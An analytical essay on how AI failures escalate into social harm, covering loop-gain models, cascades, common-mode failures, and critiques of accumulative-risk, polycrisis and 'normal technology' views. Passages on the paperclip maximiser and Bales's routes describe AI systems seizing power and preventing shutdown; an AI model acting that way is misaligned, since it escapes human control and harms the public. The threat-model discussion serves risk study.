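# How AI failures grow into large social harms: the combined effect of capability, robustness, depth of use, social cohesion and political confrontation

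## Five factors and what it means for them to amplify one another

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems make mistakes constantly. Most do little lasting damage to society, but a few do a great deal. In August 2020 the British government withdrew exam grades that an algorithm had set for pupils in England, four days after publishing them. In the Netherlands, a risk-scoring algorithm helped the tax authority choose which parents claiming childcare benefit to investigate. Over several years officials wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, many families fell into debt, and the cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021. Both systems scored citizens with a statistical model and gave some people worse results for reasons unrelated to anything they had done.

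The technical fault alone probably does not explain the size of the damage. Five factors together may explain it: how capable the system is, how robust it is, how deeply people depend on it, how cohesive the society is, and how hostile its politics are. A stronger version of this idea is that the factors also amplify one another's effects. Testing that requires a way to judge each factor and a clear definition of "amplify".

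### The five factors

*Capability* is what an AI system can do, and how well, when it works as intended. Developers and outside testers judge it with benchmarks, standard sets of scored tasks. The EU's AI Act uses a cruder measure, presuming that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so may pose a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ elementary arithmetic operations. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) object in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* that this threshold can catch large models that few institutions rely on and miss small ones deep inside critical infrastructure. Benchmarks have a similar weakness. Drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that benchmarks indicate whether an ability exists, but not how likely or consequential its use would be.

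*Technical robustness* is how reliably a system keeps working correctly under errors, unusual inputs or attack. The obvious measure is an error rate, taken in bad conditions as well as good ones. The number of mistakes also depends on how many decisions the system makes: a 1% error rate produces ten mistakes in an office that handles 1,000 claims and 100,000 in one that handles ten million. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that a reliable system can still be unsafe, since it may consistently carry out an unsafe course of action.

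*Depth of application* is how many people and essential functions depend on a system, and how hard it is to do without it. User share measures only the number of people. The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, puts its heaviest duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, roughly a tenth of the population. But a video app of that size could shut down for a week without much consequence, while an ambulance dispatch system with a few hundred operators could not. It matters more what people would use instead, how fast they could switch, and whether anyone still knows how to do the job by hand. Sienicki and Sienicki note that an organisation can have both the legal authority and the physical means to turn a system off, yet find it very hard to do so because it has no workable alternative. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments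 could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, applies the same reasoning to whole countries. It argues that the more the economy, the military and daily life rely on AI, the greater the most visible losses from restraining it.

*Social cohesion* is people's trust in one another and in common institutions, and their readiness to cooperate. *Social Cohesion* (Leininger, Burchi and colleagues, 2021) adds an inclusive identity, which lets different groups belong at the same time, and separates horizontal ties among people from vertical ties between people and the state. Researchers mostly measure both kinds of ties with surveys, which show very large differences between countries. In Pew Research Center's *Where most people trust others and where they don’t around the world* (2025), 83% of Swedish adults agreed that most people can be trusted, compared with 55% of Americans and 14% of Turks.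 On vertical trust, OECD's *Trust steadies but people still do not feel heard* (2026) found that, on average across member countries, 40% of people had high or moderately high trust in their national government and 43% had low or no trust. Courts, police and the civil service scored significantly better, which matters if a judge rather than a minister has to correct a failure.

However, a high score is not always reassuring. Leininger and colleagues warn that trust and cooperation can work against cohesion when they exist only within one group. A close-knit majority may be very good at organising against a minority.

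*Political confrontation* is open struggle between organised groups or states that try to defeat one another rather than solve a shared problem. Counts of riots, political killings and armed clashes give a rough measure of it. Surveys instead measure *affective polarisation*, which is dislike and distrust of people on the other political side, as distinct from disagreement over policy. The main American survey series asks people to rate the parties on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100. Good Authority's *Americans’ views of the opposite party have declined even further* (2025) reports that the average rating of the opposite party in live interviews fell from 48 in 1978 to 31 in 2016 and 26 in 2024.

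Part of the long fall in these ratings may come from a change in the survey's wording. Until 1982 it asked about "Democrats" and "Republicans", and afterwards it asked about the parties, which people tend to rate lower than the parties' supporters. People who fill in the form alone also give ratings 6 to 8 points colder than people who talk to an interviewer. The political scientists Tyler and Iyengar note that American evidence on affective polarisation comes primarily from this one series, and they investigate whether its design exaggerates the problem. A cool rating is also not the same as hatred, let alone rioting, and people who intensely dislike the other side can still settle their disputes at elections.

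### Adding, multiplying, spreading and returning

Suppose an error does 10 units of harm in a calm society with plenty of substitutes. Poor robustness alone would raise the harm to 20, and deep dependence alone would raise it to 30. If the effects add, the two together raise the harm to 40, which is the original 10 plus increases of 10 and 20. If they multiply, the harm doubles and then triples, reaching 60. The extra 20 comes from *coupled amplification*, in which two or more factors increase one another's harmful effects, so that the total exceeds the sum of the separate effects.

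A large total harm therefore does not prove amplification, because a million small, unconnected injuries can produce one without any factor worsening another. Hacker and colleagues make a related distinction between simple aggregation and collective harms, in which a social or institutional function breaks down and the loss exceeds the sum of the individual injuries.

It is tempting to go all the way and multiply all five factors together. That seems too strict. In a product, a single zero makes the whole thing zero, so an AI system that recommends a lethal drug dose would count as harmless in any country without political confrontation. Sienicki and Sienicki make this objection to multiplying risk factors in general, and offer a looser form as an illustration:

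score = σ(b₀ + Σ bᵢzᵢ + Σ bᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ)

Here each z is the level of one factor, each bᵢ is the weight of that factor alone, and each bᵢⱼ is the weight of a pair acting together. The function σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ) is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. A factor at zero now removes only the terms that contain it. The curve also lets harm rise steeply over a short range without a sudden jump. Nobody has estimated the weights, and there are many of them, because five factors make ten pairs, as Jackson and colleagues count for any model with five parameters. Most current AI risk models avoid this problem by assuming that their parameters are independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified.

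Sums and products describe how large a harm is, but not how it spreads. In a *cascade*, a failure in one part causes failures in others. For example, a power cut stops the phones, and without phones delivery firms cannot route their lorries. The damage spreads until it meets a barrier or no connected parts are left to fail. In a *feedback loop*, the chain of effects returns to its starting point. Sienicki and Sienicki give the example of a communications failure that hinders emergency coordination, which delays repairs and so prolongs the communications failure.

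A loop can also be damping, which means it shrinks the change that started it. If bad grades lead pupils to protest, and the protests make a minister withdraw the grades, the harm has led to its own repair. If the protests instead made the minister more determined to keep the grades, the loop would be reinforcing. Loud public conflict after an AI failure therefore does not show by itself which kind of loop is operating, because that depends on whether the conflict helped or hindered the repair.

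In a *common-mode failure*, many parts break at around the same time because something exposes a weakness they share, whereas in a cascade the failure passes from one part to the next. Hacker and colleagues describe a language model underneath hundreds of applications, whose biased outputs appear in hiring, lending and content moderation. Separate models can also fail together if their makers trained them on similar data. Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* describes a related 2023 study of commercially deployed systems. In dermatology imaging, the researchers found new forms of racial disparity in the models' predictions that did not appear in those of human dermatologists.

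Cascades and common-mode failures need different remedies. Cutting connections stops a cascade but does nothing for a common-mode failure. Preventing that requires parts that differ from one another. The distinction also affects how much protection several safeguards provide together. If three checks each miss one bad decision in ten and their errors are independent, all three miss the same decision one time in a thousand. If they rely on the same model and share its blind spots, all three could miss it one time in ten.

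### A toy loop

In this example, which uses invented numbers, an AI failure causes 10 units of harm. Some of that harm becomes public conflict, some of the conflict blocks repair, and the lack of repair causes new harm, which starts the cycle again. Each of these three links passes on a share of what it receives. The *loop gain*, g, is the share of the original harm that returns as new harm after one cycle, and it equals the three links' shares multiplied together.

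If each link is 0.7, the gain is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.34. The first trip adds 3.4 units to the original 10, the second adds 1.2, the third 0.4, and so on. For any gain g below 1, the series 10 + 10g + 10g² + … converges to 10/(1 − g).

| Links (conflict, blocked repair, new harm) | Loop gain | Total harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.34 | 15 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.73 | 37 |
| 0.97, 0.97, 0.97 | 0.91 | 115 |
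| 0.97, 0.5, 0.97 | 0.47 | 19 |

Raising each link from 0.9 to 0.97, an increase of less than 10%, triples the total. If the real world works anything like this, two countries could look nearly identical in every survey and still suffer very different damage from the same fault.

In the last row, the society is just as quick to turn harm into conflict and just as dependent on the system, but its repair process is protected, so only half of the conflict gets in the way of repairs. The total drops from 115 to 19, so a failure can be contained without fixing the whole society. Because the gain is the product of the links, cutting any one of them to 0.5 would do the same, and cutting any one to zero would leave only the original 10.

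The formula fails when the gain is 1 or more. At exactly 1, each trip adds another 10 units, without end. With links of 1.05, the gain is about 1.16 and the formula gives minus 63, while the running total after ten trips is 254 and still rising. Real harm cannot rise forever. Either it levels off, because the conflict runs out of new people to draw in or the public tires of it, or something collapses, such as the agency that was supposed to do the repairs. To describe either outcome, a model has to let the links change as harm accumulates, which the simple sum cannot do.

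The five factors fit fairly naturally into the loop. Robustness and depth of application help set the initial 10. Low cohesion and high affective polarisation should strengthen the link from harm to conflict. According to *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026), small disturbances in affectively polarised societies can create durable partisan divisions, even over non-political matters. Political confrontation can obstruct joint action, which Sienicki and Sienicki list among the ways a society loses the capacity to coordinate its response. Depth also matters at the end of the loop, because people who cannot leave a broken system keep suffering from it. All this is plausible, but nobody has measured any of the three links for a real AI failure.

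### Why capability cuts both ways

Capability has no obvious place in the loop because it can either reduce or increase harm. A more capable system may make fewer mistakes and help people find and fix the mistakes of others. It may also do more damage if someone uses it to cause harm, even when it works exactly as intended. Jackson and colleagues treat capabilities as sources of risk that turn into harm only through the people who use them and the weaknesses of whatever they are used on. Sienicki and Sienicki add that a system of limited ability can have large consequences if it is widely deployed or has a critical role.

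Better performance also has a less direct effect, through dependence. People hand more work to systems that perform well and let the alternatives lapse. Suppose, in the toy loop, that a better system halves the initial harm from 10 to 5. With the links still at 0.9, the total also halves, from 37 to about 18. But suppose everyone also drops their substitutes because the system works so well. More people then feel each failure, officials hesitate to switch the system off, and nobody has a fallback. If that raises all three links to 0.97, the total is 57, so the better system does more harm than the worse one even though the initial harm is half as large. Whether this happens depends on the fallbacks, so it can't be determined from a benchmark score.

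### "Resonance"

Some authors call this sort of amplification *resonance*, a word with a precise meaning in physics. A swing has a natural rhythm, and someone who pushes in time with it adds a little energy on each pass, so small pushes build up a large motion. The motion stops growing when friction removes as much energy per swing as the pushes supply. For a simple oscillator driven at its natural frequency, the size of the motion is inversely proportional to the damping, so halving the damping doubles the motion.

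Very little of the physics of resonance carries over. Nobody has measured a natural frequency for public anger, and a scandal is not a regular series of pushes. The toy loop doesn't depend on timing, since a single shock sets it off. "Resonance" is therefore a metaphor here, sometimes for coupled amplification and sometimes just for an outsized public reaction. The comparison is still useful for thinking about damping. In the simple theory, a resonant peak grows without limit as friction approaches zero, much as 10/(1 − g) does as g approaches 1, so in both cases it helps to look for whatever damps the response.

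### Is there a tested model of all five?

Searches in English and Chinese in late 2026 found no published and tested model that contains all five factors, only partial ones.

*Polarization by Design* (2025) is a formal model in which political elites choose how far to divide the public. With a single elite, cheaper AI persuasion speeds up polarisation. When rival elites alternate in power, competition can either dampen or amplify it. The model deliberately leaves out the social harms of polarisation, including lost cohesion, political violence and a weaker capacity to solve common problems, which are the main subject of the toy loop. Liang and Ma (2024), in *生成式人工智能实践下的社会观念分化探析*, simulated a population whose members exchange opinions with one another and with language models. Opinion became more divided the more the models differed in outlook, but where opinion was already divided, the models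 could narrow the division. The simulation covers only opinions and does not include a failing system or its repair.

Other work offers frameworks rather than equations. Weng (2025), in *从二阶防控到四阶规避*, proposes safety thresholds, worst-case planning and redundancy to guard against a "Chernobyl accident" in AI. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, analyse failures of social and political institutions as general-purpose AI spreads through them. Broader accounts describe how harms accumulate, and Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, describes how they worsen one another. There is also an index of political stress that predates modern AI.

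The gap has several causes. One is limited data. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (2026), a review, lists limited empirical evidence on AI's effects on social cohesion among the field's research gaps. Another is the available tools. Bayesian networks, a standard way to represent how risks depend on one another, do not allow arrows to run in a circle, so Jackson and colleagues note that these networks cannot directly represent feedback loops without extensions. Finally, there are far too few well-documented social disasters involving AI to cover every combination of the five factors, since there are 32 combinations even if each factor is marked only as high or low.

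Jackson and colleagues face a harder version of this problem because they model catastrophic misuse and some kinds of loss of control. These events have not happened, so there is nothing to check the models against, and waiting for them to happen would defeat the purpose. For social harms on the scale of the Dutch affair, there are past cases, and researchers can at least examine which of the links were present in each and what broke them.

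## Proposed models of how separate AI harms combine

The toy loop kept its links fixed, but one AI failure may leave a society worse or better at handling the next. Several authors have tried to describe how this could happen, in words rather than equations. Most write about *existential catastrophe*, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential, but their mechanisms don't depend on that scale. If damaged trust makes the next failure harder to repair, the same effect should appear after a riot or a benefits scandal.

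### Slow erosion and a final trigger

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two routes to existential catastrophe. On the *decisive* hypothesis, a single abrupt event causes the catastrophe. The standard example is the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It describes an AI system far more intelligent than people whose only goal is to make paperclips. Computing power, factories and preventing anyone from switching it off all help with that goal, so the system takes over the economy and eliminates the people in its way. Each gain in resources makes the next one easier, and no opposing force slows the process.

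On Kasirzadeh's *accumulative* hypothesis, many smaller AI disruptions wear down society's resilience over time, until a modest shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. No single AI system is dangerous enough to cause this alone. She compares the process to greenhouse gas emissions, which seem minor individually but are significant in total. Societies can partly recover along the way, so her curve for this route zigzags, but it trends towards greater fragility. In terms of the toy loop, each disruption nudges the loop gain closer to 1.

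The two hypotheses also imply different policies. Kasirzadeh thinks decisive risks need centralised control, much like the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons. For accumulative risks, she proposes a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share their findings, as financial regulators do when they track risks to the whole banking system.

An earlier version of the argument treats AI as a *risk factor*, something that need not cause a catastrophe itself but makes one more likely or leaves people less able to respond to one. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) applies the term to AI that already exists. For example, a sense that two powers are in an AI arms race could discourage them from cooperating on anything and so raise the chance of war.

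Kasirzadeh adds a sequence of four steps, which she takes from systems analysis, the study of how connected parts behave together:

- *Perturbation*: something small goes wrong, such as a software bug in one AI model.
- *Network propagation*: the fault reaches other systems that rely on the model.
- *Compounding or cascading*: errors grow as further systems build on flawed output, or through a feedback loop.
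- *Catastrophic transition*: past a threshold, the whole network changes abruptly, like glass that shatters under rising pressure.

Engineers and financial regulators know the first three steps well from power cuts and trading errors. The argument depends mostly on the last step, which is the hardest to check.

Something like this happens in at least one mathematical model. Kasirzadeh cites a 2010 paper by Sergey Buldyrev and colleagues about two networks that depend on each other, such as a power grid and the communications network that controls it. Each node needs a working partner in the other network and a connection to the main body of its own. Removing nodes from one network disables their partners in the other. That cuts off more nodes there, whose partners then fail too, and so on.

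In the simplest random version, with an average of four connections per node, a network on its own keeps a connected core until it loses about 75% of its nodes, while the coupled pair collapses completely once one network loses about 39% of its nodes. Nearly a third of the nodes still work just before that point, so the collapse is abrupt.

Nodes in the model fail when they lose a partner or a connection. Kasirzadeh describes the mechanism as overload, in which failed parts shift their burden onto others, but no load moves between nodes in the model. Sienicki and Sienicki add that applying the result to real infrastructure requires evidence about its dependencies and protections. A hospital with a diesel generator, for example, does not immediately lose power when its partner in the grid fails.

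Kasirzadeh applies the four steps to three subsystems: economic, political and military. In the economy, AI takes over routine mental work and more of the financial trading, and the gains go disproportionately to people who already have the means to adapt, which widens the gap between them and everyone else. In politics, governments use AI to watch their citizens, the citizens resist, and the governments respond with more surveillance, which weakens democratic institutions. Military uses of AI in turn affect the economy and politics, because they influence which technologies states develop and how much power states hold over one another.

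The surveillance loop is the most specific of these, so it is probably the easiest to check against real events. But resistance could also lead to a court ruling or an election that ends the surveillance, and Kasirzadeh doesn't explain what would determine which outcome occurs.

### The "perfect storm" of 2040

Kasirzadeh offers a thought experiment called "the perfect storm MISTER" to show how separate AI harms might combine. The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement.

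By 2040 in this story, AI assistants and connected household devices are everywhere. Fake material has made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals have linked hacked devices into networks that can attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Both democracies and dictatorships run mass surveillance, and people censor themselves in case someone is watching. The story includes two figures that are not forecasts: automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. The global economy has split into an American-led bloc and one centred on China.

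Then the crisis begins. The table follows it link by link. The last column lists some ordinary brakes that the scenario leaves out.

| Link | What had already made it worse | Possible brake |
|---|---|---|
| An AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents | Insecure connected devices | Operators isolate sections of the grid and run them by hand |
| The blackouts crash financial markets | Markets already unstable from AI-driven manipulation | Exchanges suspend trading |
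| Economic losses lead to protests and riots | Mass unemployment and extreme inequality | Governments distribute emergency money and food |
| Unrest and distrust hold up the restoration of order | Years of disinformation | Local officials whom people still trust |
| Volatile conditions turn small AI errors into failures in hospitals and communications | Heavy dependence on AI | Staff go back to manual procedures |
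| Governments absorbed by crises at home cannot coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into wars | Rival economic blocs | Ceasefires and direct lines between militaries |

A simultaneous blackout on three continents is an odd trigger for illustrating the hypothesis that a worn-down society collapses under a modest shock, because it would be a disaster for any society. A better illustration would compare the effects of the same small shock on a healthy world and a worn-down one.

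The ending is also poorly supported, because wars and widespread dysfunction are not permanent collapse, and past civilisations fell without ruining humanity's future. Kasirzadeh replies to this objection that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and points to Covid-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that trouble can spread quickly, but most of those economies and supply chains recovered, so it does little to show that the damage would be permanent.

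Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting disruptions. Kasirzadeh answers that the complexity is realistic, and that monitoring could detect early signs of instability. But monitoring requires knowing what to look for, and she leaves locating the critical thresholds and building and validating dynamic models to later research. Until someone does this work, it is hard to say what would count against the hypothesis, because a society that has absorbed ten shocks might be resilient or might be one shock away from the threshold.

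### Bales's polycrisis model

Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, explains more specifically why one harm would make another worse. He proposes a *polycrisis* model, in which several linked crises amplify one another.

Bales assumes a world politically much like today's, in which power stays spread among many people, companies and governments. AI becomes more capable and more widely used. Change is fast, but slow enough for people to deal with it, at least with the help of AI tools. No AI agent pursues its goals as insatiably as the paperclip maximiser. These assumptions exclude the decisive route, so any catastrophe has to begin another way.

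The model then makes three claims:

- HARMS: AI will cause several distinct kinds of harm.
- INTERACTION: together they will do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone.
- CATASTROPHE: the combined damage will be enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe.

For HARMS, Bales discusses cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, weapons, accidents, lower wages and employment, and the concentration of wealth and power. His discussion of accidents bears on robustness and depth of use. AI could increase accidental harm if it is worse than people at a job but cheap enough that firms use it anyway. It could also increase accidental harm if it is better than people but its rarer failures bring down a whole interconnected system instead of one part.

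Bales prefers to argue for INTERACTION through a single mechanism that covers many pairs of harms. Some harms weaken society's general capacity to respond to problems, so all the others do more damage. He could instead have argued one pair at a time, across the 21 pairs these seven harms make. For example, inequality might alienate people and make them more willing to believe disinformation. He describes four ways the single mechanism could work.

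One proposed mechanism is a broken social contract. Drawing partly on Peter Turchin's theory of political instability, Bales argues that rising inequality pushes more people to compete for elite positions, and that those who fail may try to overthrow the elite with support from an alienated public. The conflict then weakens the state. Institutions may also run out of capacity. In Britain, Covid consumed so many governmental, medical and scientific resources that the health systems had little to spare at the peaks. Repeated disasters can also exhaust the public and make people defeatist.

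Elites may fail to act because their money protects them. For example, the shutdown of a public hospital matters less to someone who can pay for a private one. Finally, shared knowledge may degrade. Disinformation can lead people to believe false things and distrust true ones, and AI is changing society so quickly that it is already hard to stay informed.

The argument about the social contract is in some tension with the one about elites. If inequality leads to attempted coups, the rich are not safe from its effects and have a strong reason to act early. Both arguments could still be true at different times, if elites feel secure until the unrest reaches them. A lot would then depend on how long they take to notice, which Bales does not try to estimate.

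Bales then suggests three routes from a weakened society to catastrophe. One is *extreme power concentration*, in which a few people, companies or states gain lasting control, helped by surveillance and automated armies. He suggests that this is compatible with the weakened states earlier in the model because the weakness could come first and open the way to an authoritarian coup.

In *systemic control loss*, organisations hand more and more decisions to AI because those that refuse lose out to competitors. The AI systems then compete on behalf of narrow groups, or pursue easily measured goals, such as GDP, instead of human wellbeing.

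In an *AI takeover*, AI systems seize power for themselves. They would need less capability to do this in a society in polycrisis, which would already have given them much of that power and would be worse at noticing the danger.

Bales calls all three routes speculative. He claims only that the model is plausible enough to deserve investigation, and compares his approach to NASA studying how a mission could fail without arguing that it will fail.

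Bales sets aside the interactions that would reduce harm, because he is interested in scenarios that go severely wrong and expects the harmful interactions to dominate there. He does mention some of the beneficial ones. A dramatic AI accident might lead to careful regulation, which would limit other harms too. AI might also help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity, or make governments more effective.

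This is a reasonable way to study a worst case, but the model can't be used to explain why some failures stay small. The omission is large because accidents that lead to regulation are not rare. Much of the safety regulation for aircraft and medicines followed disasters.

### Safe models and weak institutions

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues include the process of correction because they study how AI could break it. They describe government as a loop with three stages. In the *input* stage, people vote, protest, petition and comment. In the *processing* stage, legislatures, courts and agencies turn this input into decisions. In the *feedback* stage, these institutions announce and explain their decisions so that people can understand them, contest them and work out what to ask for next. When the loop works, it dampens bad decisions.

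AI can interfere at each stage. At the input stage, people who rely on similar models may express a narrower range of ideas in public, while personalised chatbots make each person's private beliefs more rigid. At the processing stage, agencies may receive more submissions than they can read, and plausible falsehoods take much less effort to produce than to check. At the feedback stage, AI systems can make decisions that are too opaque and too numerous for anyone to audit. Governments that buy a model from abroad may also import its developer's values without public debate.

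The seventh danger, which affects the whole loop, is that AI could reduce governments' need for their citizens' taxes, labour and military service. That need is part of the reason governments listen to citizens. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues compare such governments to states that live on oil revenue, which tend to be less accountable to their people.

Overloading an agency is probably the most concrete of these mechanisms, and it doesn't require AI. After the 2020 American election, activists flooded local offices with requests for public records, and Maricopa County in Arizona had to divert substantial staff time from running elections.

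It also has a clear threshold. An office that can read 100 submissions a day keeps up when it receives 95, but when it receives 110, its backlog grows by ten a day. The office might then introduce fees or complicated forms, which mostly keep out people with little time or money. It could instead use AI to sort the submissions, but the sorting system's errors would then affect who gets heard.

These harms can arise without a faulty model. A thousand honest comments, each drafted by an accurate and polite chatbot, take as long to read as a thousand misleading ones. *Position: Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* (2026) makes the same case, and separates these risks from toxic or biased outputs because the risks arise from widespread deployment rather than any individual output. Robustness is therefore not enough to prevent these harms when depth of use is high.

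Safety training can contribute to the problem. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that the methods that make models helpful and inoffensive also narrow the range of ideas they express and encourage them to agree with users. Better training could help with other problems, for instance by making a model's explanations of its decisions more faithful, but it would not reduce the volume of submissions.

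They also describe a case in which the loop worked. In 2024, fake advertisements impersonating public figures spread on social media in Taiwan. The authorities brought together 447 randomly selected citizens in 44 online rooms, and an AI tool combined their proposals the same day. The citizens preferred regulating platforms' conduct, including liability for unsolicited deepfakes, to removing particular content. A law passed with support from several parties, and impersonation advertisements fell by 94% within a year.

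That is an impressive drop, though we can't tell from a before-and-after figure how much of it the law caused. Audrey Tang, who co-wrote the paper, was Taiwan's digital minister until May 2024 and so is not a neutral observer. Still, the case includes an institution that responds to an AI harm and reduces it, which Kasirzadeh's scenario and Bales's model both lack.

### Harms that coincide and harms that interact

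Kasirzadeh, Bales, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues do not estimate how strong the links in their models are. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues propose simulations to find out, for example, how many submissions it takes before an agency can no longer pick out the useful ones. Without estimates, it is easy to mistake harms that merely happen together for harms that make one another worse. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that "correlation alone does not demonstrate a cascade", since a common-mode failure, in which several things fail from one shared cause, would look the same.

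Suppose two services each have a 10% chance of failing in a given year, and each failure causes a loss of 100. Both services fail in the same year 1% of the time if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if they rely on the same AI model and always fail together. The expected total loss is 20 a year in both cases, because neither failure helps cause the other or increases its loss.

INTERACTION therefore requires more than correlation between failures, because Bales assesses it by expected harm. One failure has to affect the other. For example, if the repair crews cannot cope when both services fail, the total harm might be 300 instead of 200.

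| Expected yearly loss | Double failure costs 200 | Double failure costs 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 20 | 21 |
| Failures that always coincide | 20 | 30 |

The interaction adds 1 to the expected loss when the failures are independent and 10 when they always coincide. Common-mode failure therefore makes amplification happen much more often, though it is not itself a form of amplification. Running the two services on different models could remove most of the extra loss, even if the repair crews stayed just as overstretched.

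In a real case, an investigator would have to ask whether the second failure would have happened, or done as much harm, without the first. In the MISTER scenario, the grids on three continents fail together from a common cause, a single coordinated attack. The market crash that follows is a cascade, because it would not have happened when it did without the blackouts.

Expert surveys of individual risks cannot settle this either. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks. The experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of leading to a catastrophic outcome within five years if organisations and governments carried on as usual. Catastrophic outcomes included, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

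If those 18 risks were independent and each had a chance of exactly 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. If they were 18 descriptions of the same event, it would be 10%. The true figure is presumably in between, because some of the categories overlap, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge. For instance, an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon fits under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks".

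### Would ordinary resilience absorb the shocks?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI is "normal" in the way that electricity and the internet are, a view that would make all these models less alarming. In their view, AI may transform society, but people should not think of it as a separate species with a will of its own. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they stress that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

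Their case depends largely on *diffusion*, the process by which people take up a new technology. In slides that share the essay's title, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes the invention of a method, the development of useful products, early adoption, and the longer adaptation that follows. A model is far from being a product, and success on a test does not show that a product is useful.

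The best version of the argument, applied to the models above, is roughly that AI harms have little opportunity to interact because institutions adopt the technology slowly. A company can release a more capable AI model overnight, but a hospital or tax office needs years to reorganise its work around it. During those years, staff discover many of the faults while the system is still small and the old procedure still exists. Failures mostly come one at a time, and courts, insurers, journalists and regulators deal with them as they do with the failures of other technologies. On this view, the harms rarely coincide, so the total stays close to the sum of the parts.

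In *at a glance*, a list of their main essays, Narayanan and Kapoor summarise one as claiming that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts. The threshold in Kasirzadeh's fourth step concerns how fragile society has become, and a fragile society could cross it without any advance in AI, so the two claims do not directly conflict.

Their more recent statements include conditions. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defends the framework "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly improve AI systems. In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, maintained that human and organisational change limits the pace of transformation more than progress in capabilities does. But they also wrote that existing institutions need serious reform,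 and that resilience is the most neglected defence against AI risks and must become central. They evidently do not expect resilience to develop without deliberate effort, and on this point they are closer to Bales than the word "normal" suggests.

Some critics reject the idea that people will remain the bottleneck. The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, argues that the whole dispute depends on whether AI will eventually do everything a person can, including managing other AI systems. If it does, firms will not have to wait for their staff to adapt. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, another reply from 2026, argues that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay remains popular mainly because people wish it were true, and that superintelligent AI would bring tremendous changes.

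People's wish to believe something is not evidence against it. How far AI's abilities will extend is a much more serious question, but it matters less for the failures discussed here. The Dutch risk-scoring system contributed to a disaster even though it could not do everything a person can.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' reply does apply to such systems. They accept that institutions adapted to the printing press and the internet, but argue that institutions may now have years to adjust rather than decades. They also cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's argument that AI can erode the political and organisational capacity on which adaptation depends. Bales's model describes the same mechanism. Slow diffusion is a weaker defence against this erosion than against a sudden shock, because an office that comes to depend on a system over ten years may never reach a point where anyone sees a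 reason to stop.

Researchers could test this disagreement without waiting for a catastrophe by comparing how long a country takes to fix repeated failures. If AI harms are wearing down the capacity to respond, a country should take longer to fix its third comparable failure than its first. If ordinary resilience is enough, repairs should take about as long each time, or get faster as institutions learn. The comparison would have to account for the size of each failure and how deeply people depended on the system, since both could also make repairs slower.

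## Proposed models of public reaction, shared belief and political stress

How well a country recovers from a failure depends partly on how people react to it. Different models of this reaction cover public alarm about a hazard, false beliefs that people and AI systems pass back and forth, and political pressures that build up over decades.

### The social amplification of risk

In 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, judged that the radiation was unlikely to kill anyone. Yet the accident devastated the company that owned the plant, brought in stricter rules and increased opposition to nuclear power. They proposed a framework to explain why a hazard that experts consider minor can have such large effects.

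"The Social Amplification of Risk" treats news of a hazard as a signal that passes through a series of "stations", such as scientists, journalists, campaigners, officials and friends. Each station strengthens some parts of the signal, weakens others and passes on the result. Weakening, which the paper calls attenuation, can leave the public largely unworried about serious dangers, as happened with radon gas in homes and driving without a seat belt.

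Amplification happens in two stages. In the first, the transfer of information, a signal grows if coverage is heavy, experts disagree in public, the story is dramatic, or it evokes powerful images such as mushroom clouds. Even balanced coverage may frighten people, because reassurance doesn't necessarily cancel out alarm.

In the second stage, people interpret the information and respond. Their response depends heavily on what the event seems to reveal about the future. A train crash that kills many people may cause little wider disturbance because everyone understands trains, while a small reactor accident may suggest that nobody is in control and worse is coming. On this account, an error by an unfamiliar AI system could cause more alarm than the same error by a clerk. Once a risk becomes an issue in a political campaign or a conflict between groups, views polarise and people on each side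 resist new information.

The response then causes a second round of damage. When Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese, rival French producers celebrated at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese from all producers then fell by more than 25%. A response can also increase the physical danger. After Three Mile Island, nuclear plants around the world shut down and restarted more often for safety checks, although those are the riskiest phases of operation.

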